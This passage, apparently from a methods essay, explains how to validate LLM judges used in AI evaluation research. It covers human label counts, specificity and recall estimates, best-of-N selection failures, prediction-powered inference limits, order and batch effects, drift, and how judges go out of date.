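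Naboulsi then labelled another 150 citations without looking at the pipeline's evidence. This sample was chosen to include many more fabrications. When the results were weighted to match the full collection, the pipeline was right on 72% of citations and the judge that always answers "real" was right on 55%, a gap far too large to be chance. The pipeline caught 57 of the 73 fabrications, a recall of 0.78, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.86. If a fabricated citation counts as a bad answer, this recall is the pipeline's specificity. The 72% is not evidence that the pipeline got worse after the first check, because the citations came from different models and the second sample was deliberately harder.

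The larger sample also revealed a fault that the 96% figure did not show. The judge had never examined citations that the databases confirmed, and of 20 such citations, only 12 were correctly labelled real. Naboulsi had the judge check 6,852 of them. They affected 26.4% of responses when the prompt asked for citations and 14.6% when it asked only for a long answer. Because the error was uneven, correcting it more than doubled the gap in fabrication between those two prompts among post-trained models, from 12.6 to 28.4 points.

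One person supplied all the labels, so we can't tell how often a second reader would have disagreed. The recall of 0.78 was calculated from raw counts, and Naboulsi drew the sample partly according to the pipeline's own verdicts. As with any enriched sample, the raw figure may not match recall in the population the sample came from.

Suppose a judge passes 900 answers, 90 of them bad, and rejects 100, 80 of them bad. It catches 80 of the 170 bad answers, or 47%. A team that labels 100 passed answers and all 100 rejected ones will find about 10 bad answers in the first group and 80 in the second. From the raw counts, the team would conclude that the judge catches 80 out of 90, or 89%. To correct this, the team has to count each labelled answer from the passed group nine times, because it stands for nine answers. Choosing harder prompts is a simpler way to find bad answers, provided the paper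 reports error rates for those prompts and not for the whole benchmark.

### Agreement pooled across training methods

A much larger human check can still leave the important comparison untested. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences: DPO, the related methods ORPO and KTO, and PPO, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning against a reward model. Llama 3.1 70B judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer on qualities such as factuality, safety and conciseness. Experts applied the same criteria to 1,920 question-response pairs. They agreed with the judge on 98.4% of safety verdicts and 84.8% of verdicts on proactivity, meaning whether a refusal also offers a constructive alternative.

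Few papers on training methods check their judge this thoroughly. But each agreement figure covers one quality and pools the training methods, while the paper's conclusions are about differences between methods. A judge that scored PPO's refusals too high and ORPO's too low could have the same pooled agreement as one that favored neither method.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much a judge's disagreement with the reference standard can distort model scores and rankings. A judge that agrees with the standard on a share *r* of one model's pass-or-fail verdicts can misstate that model's score by up to 1 − *r*, because all its errors may point in the same direction. It is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). That threshold is 3.2 percentage points at 98.4% agreement and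 about 30 at 84.8%.

So the human check gives good support to claims of large differences in safety, but little to claims of modest differences in proactivity. Even the 3.2-point figure assumes 98.4% agreement on every method. If the labelled safety responses came equally from the four methods and all the disagreements were on one method, the judge would be wrong on 6.4% of that method's answers.

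These are worst cases, and the real errors may well have been similar across methods. If the 1,920 pairs were split evenly over five qualities and four methods, each combination would have 96 labels, enough for a rough comparison. Sorting the existing labels by method would therefore largely show whether the errors were similar, without any new labeling.

A smaller complication is that the judge model wrote the reference answers for two of the safety test sets, and the researchers then reviewed and corrected them. As on AlpacaEval, most of any self-preference should cancel out when the methods are compared.

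### How many labels

In the earlier worked example, the judge's specificity was 0.8 on the baseline's answers and 0.6 on the new model's. Detecting such a difference depends on the number of bad answers in the sample, because good answers carry no information about specificity. For an interval that extends a distance *h* either side of the estimated difference, each arm needs about

m = 1.96² × [Sp_A(1 − Sp_A) + Sp_B(1 − Sp_B)] / h²

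bad answers, where Sp_A and Sp_B are the two specificities. With specificities of 0.8 and 0.6, 100 bad answers per arm give an interval of about 12 points either way. An interval that wide would exclude zero nearly nine times in ten if the true difference were 20 points.

If 40% of a model's answers are bad, finding 100 bad answers takes about 250 labelled outputs per arm. Those outputs would also include about 150 good answers, enough to compare sensitivities near 0.9 to within about seven points. If 10% are bad, finding 100 takes 1,000 outputs per arm.

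Whether that is precise enough depends on the size of the claimed gain. When 40% of answers are bad, 12 points of uncertainty in specificity produces about five points of uncertainty in the pass rate. That precision can help support a claimed gain of ten points, but not one of two points. Narrowing the interval for specificity to five points either way would require labelling about 1,500 outputs per arm to get 600 bad answers, and would still leave two points of uncertainty in the pass rate.

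These calculations assume that the labels are right. If labellers often mistake bad answers for good ones, the estimates of the judge's error rates will be wrong too, and extra labels of the same kind won't help. Having two people label some of the answers independently shows how serious the problem is.

### Choosing among answers to the same prompt

Many training methods use a judge to pick the best of several answers, either to show to a user or to build preference pairs for DPO. A judge can choose badly even when its scores correlate well with the reference standard overall.

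Part of the overall correlation between a judge's scores and people's scores comes from differences between prompts. If both give high marks to nearly every answer to an easy question and low marks to nearly every answer to a hard one, their scores will correlate across the dataset even if the judge can't tell which answer to a given question is best.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across the whole dataset, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average, which leaves the differences between answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer it scored highest gave 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given over a random one. GPT-5 picked the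 best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Ties were one cause. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the scale's 101 possible scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in 67% of comparisons. If four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the selection is random, and the selected answer has a quality of 0.74 on average instead of 0.90.

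Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Some of these pairs were very easy, which inflates both figures, and the benefit was less consistent when the judge had to choose among four answers with a limited number of comparisons. Landesberg also took the reference scores from an earlier data release instead of collecting new labels.

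GPT-5 might still rank models well, since random errors average out over many prompts. But a team that uses a judge to select training data should report how well the judge ranks several answers to the same prompt, and how often it rates them as tied.

### Using the judge to save labels

A judge can reduce the number of human labels a team needs, but not to zero. Prediction-powered inference, for example, combines a few human labels with many verdicts from the judge. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between verdicts and labels over one model's answers. With unlimited verdicts, the number of labels needed for a given precision falls by a share ρ². For pass-or-fail grades, where θ is the model's true accuracy, *p* its pass rate and J the judge's Youden's J on its answers,

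ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

In the worked example, ρ² is 0.50 for the baseline and 0.28 for the new model, on which the judge's errors are worse. The judge could therefore cut labelling by at most half for the baseline and just over a quarter for the new model.

Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate at grading a model's answers than the model is at producing them. Such a judge can save at most half the labels, however many answers it grades. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten correct ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, but half of its rejections are wrong. By the formula, it can save at most 44% of the labels.

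The proof covers methods that guarantee an unbiased result from randomly chosen labels, without assuming anything about how the judge errs. It does not apply when the judge is clearly more accurate than the model it evaluates, which is common in method papers because they often train small models. A judge can also be more accurate because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, it can in theory multiply the value of each label by up to eight, rather than two.

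In practice, large savings were rare. When Dorner and colleagues tested leading models of 2024 as pass-or-fail judges of exam answers, the saving exceeded half only when the judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, using GPT-4 as the judge never saved more than half. Newer judges may do better on the same answers, but the limit still holds for any model that is at least as good as its judge.

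Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turned the same relationship into a planning formula. The judge rates all *N* answers and people rate a random *n* of them. To match the precision of *n\** human ratings used alone, a team needs

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − ρ²)]

Suppose a team wants the precision of 200 human ratings and has the judge rate 2,000 answers. If ρ² is 0.7, Kim's formula gives 65 human ratings. With the values from the worked example, it gives 105 for the baseline and 148 for the new model. A team that assumed 0.7 for both would collect too few human ratings of the new model, which it most needs to check. The formula needs an estimate of ρ² from a pilot study, and the pilot should include answers from the new model.

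Kim also considers collecting more human labels for the kinds of item where the judge predicts them less well. In one example with two kinds of item, the plan with the fewest labels used 33 for the kind where ρ² was 0.8 and 61 for the kind where it was 0.3. In the cases Kim examined, this reduced the number of labels by at most 12.9% compared with sampling every kind at the same rate.

Arawjo's more general guidance is that people should label the same random items for every model, with at least 30 labels per model, and that the team should apply a correction even when agreement looks high. The judge isn't worth using if ρ² is below about 0.2, and 0.4 is a sensible minimum. Thirty labels are enough for the corrected statistics to work properly, but far too few to measure a 20-point difference in specificity or confirm a small gain.

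Arawjo's simulations show why the correction is needed even when agreement is high. For numerical scores, uncorrected tests were most likely to find a false difference when agreement was high. A judge with little random noise produces narrow intervals, so even a small bias towards one model can look significant. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but in one case with a kappa of 0.81, the false positive rate was still about 37%, compared with 5% for a sound test.

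The correction can also reveal a real improvement that the judge missed. In an example with constructed data, Arawjo gave an interview-coaching program new style rules that improved its feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter. The simulated judge gave higher scores to longer feedback, and its estimate of the change was −0.08 points. With 15 human labels per version, the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the judge would have passed a conventional check.

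*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate of a model's quality, and has a version for judges whose accuracy varies by type of output. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simpler method, using the judge's scores to organise a human sample. Any further correction should improve the result enough to justify its full cost.

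A study should also collect labels before correcting for a suspected bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length and found that it helped only when the reference standard did not share the judge's preference for longer answers. On Nectar, a dataset of seven answers per prompt ranked by GPT-4, the reference ranking also favoured detail, and the share of the best two answers that the method recovered fell from 0.58 to 0.52 with the correction.

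### Order, batches and drift

A judge's verdict on an answer can depend on what the judge graded just before. Some teams save money by putting many answers into a single prompt and asking for a verdict on each. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three judges accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those straight after an acceptance. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same tendency.

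Shuffling the order and averaging the verdicts is usually enough to find the best single item, but Li and Ding argue that it can mislead when a team compares two groups of items, such as the answers of two models. They measure quality on a scale where the chance of acceptance follows the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry formula. Two answers with qualities of −2 and +1 have an average chance of acceptance of 43%, while two answers at −0.5 each have a 38% chance. The more varied pair gets more acceptances even though both pairs have an average quality of −0.5.

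In simulations where the groups had equal average quality, the simple average ranked the more varied group higher in 83% of runs with 30 batches and 98% of runs with 150. The share of runs with a false significant result rose from 18% to 55%. A statistical model of the judge's behaviour kept this share near 5% with its standard test. The model estimated quality directly and accounted for order and batch effects.

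If users care how many answers are acceptable, 43% is better than 38%. The simple average misleads only if the team presents the gap as a difference in typical quality. Grading each answer in a separate prompt prevents one verdict from affecting the next, but it does not remove this difference between the two scales.

Verdicts can also drift over a long run. Naboulsi's judge examined 31,980 citations. After the first 16,500, it skipped its checks more often, and the share it called fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. Its checking later recovered, but the share was still 50%. If the judge had graded one model's citations in the first period and another's in the second, the drift alone would have made the models' fabrication rates differ by 12 points.

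Naboulsi tested whether the drift had affected some prompts more than others and found no clear evidence that it had (p = 0.12), although an interim analysis would have suggested an uneven effect (p = 0.04). When the judge re-examined 500 of the same citations, about one in six verdicts changed, at similar rates for both sampled periods. A team can avoid most of the risk from drift by mixing both models' answers throughout the run and regrading a small set of them at the end.

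### Why validated judges go out of date

A judge can also lose accuracy because the models it grades have changed. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models to choose which of two answers to a competition mathematics problem was correct. They trained the judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of model and training recipe, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

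Judges trained on the newer answers did better on them in every case, by up to 7.6 points, and lost little accuracy on the older ones. Judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, by as much as 10 points, in all but one of 18 comparisons. A second dataset of exam questions showed similar patterns. The study covers fine-tuned judges, so the accuracy of prompted commercial models may change differently over time.

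A published validation of a judge can only have used answers from models that existed at the time. A paper on a new training method applies the judge to a newer model, whose answers may differ from the earlier ones in ways the validation did not test, particularly if the training rewarded answers that the judge scored highly.

A judge can also become inadequate without changing, as the models it grades improve. If it grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, a model loses a mark for answering correctly where the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues proved that if every model is right wherever the judge is right, and right on some other questions too, the judge will rank the models in reverse order of accuracy. Real models don't fully meet this condition, but grading ten leading models' exam answers against Llama 3 70B's changed their ranking considerably, even though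 79% of Llama's answers were correct.

A validation study has to report its date, the exact version of the judge, the judge's full prompt and a description of the answers it covered. A later team can reuse the prompts, the labelling instructions and often the baseline's labelled answers, but it still has to label answers from its own model.

### The cost of labelling

Researchers may object that they use judges because they cannot afford this much human work. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to assess models on European executive decisions, acknowledges that adding newer models becomes harder as the organisation loses access to those experts. A new panel would also give somewhat different ratings. Expert labels on medical or legal answers are expensive for the same reasons, and a small university group may have no budget for them.

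Labeling answers to ordinary questions takes fairly little time. At three minutes per answer, 250 labels for each of two models take 25 hours, or 50 if two people read every answer. Only the comparison behind the paper's main claim needs to be validated with human labels. The team can still use the judge alone to choose settings, discard failed runs and compare minor variants, as long as it doesn't present those results as evidence of usefulness. Where questions have correct answers or a program can test the result, checks during training need hardly any human time.

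A validation study needs more human labels when the claimed gain is small. Suppose people pass or fail the answers of two models that are each right about 60% of the time. Measuring the difference to within two points would take about 4,600 labels per model if the two sets of answers were independent. Using the same prompts for both models and combining the labels with a good judge's verdicts would reduce that number, but probably not to a few hundred. A team that can't collect that many labels can still publish a two-point gain in the judge's scores, with the judge's name and version in the claim.
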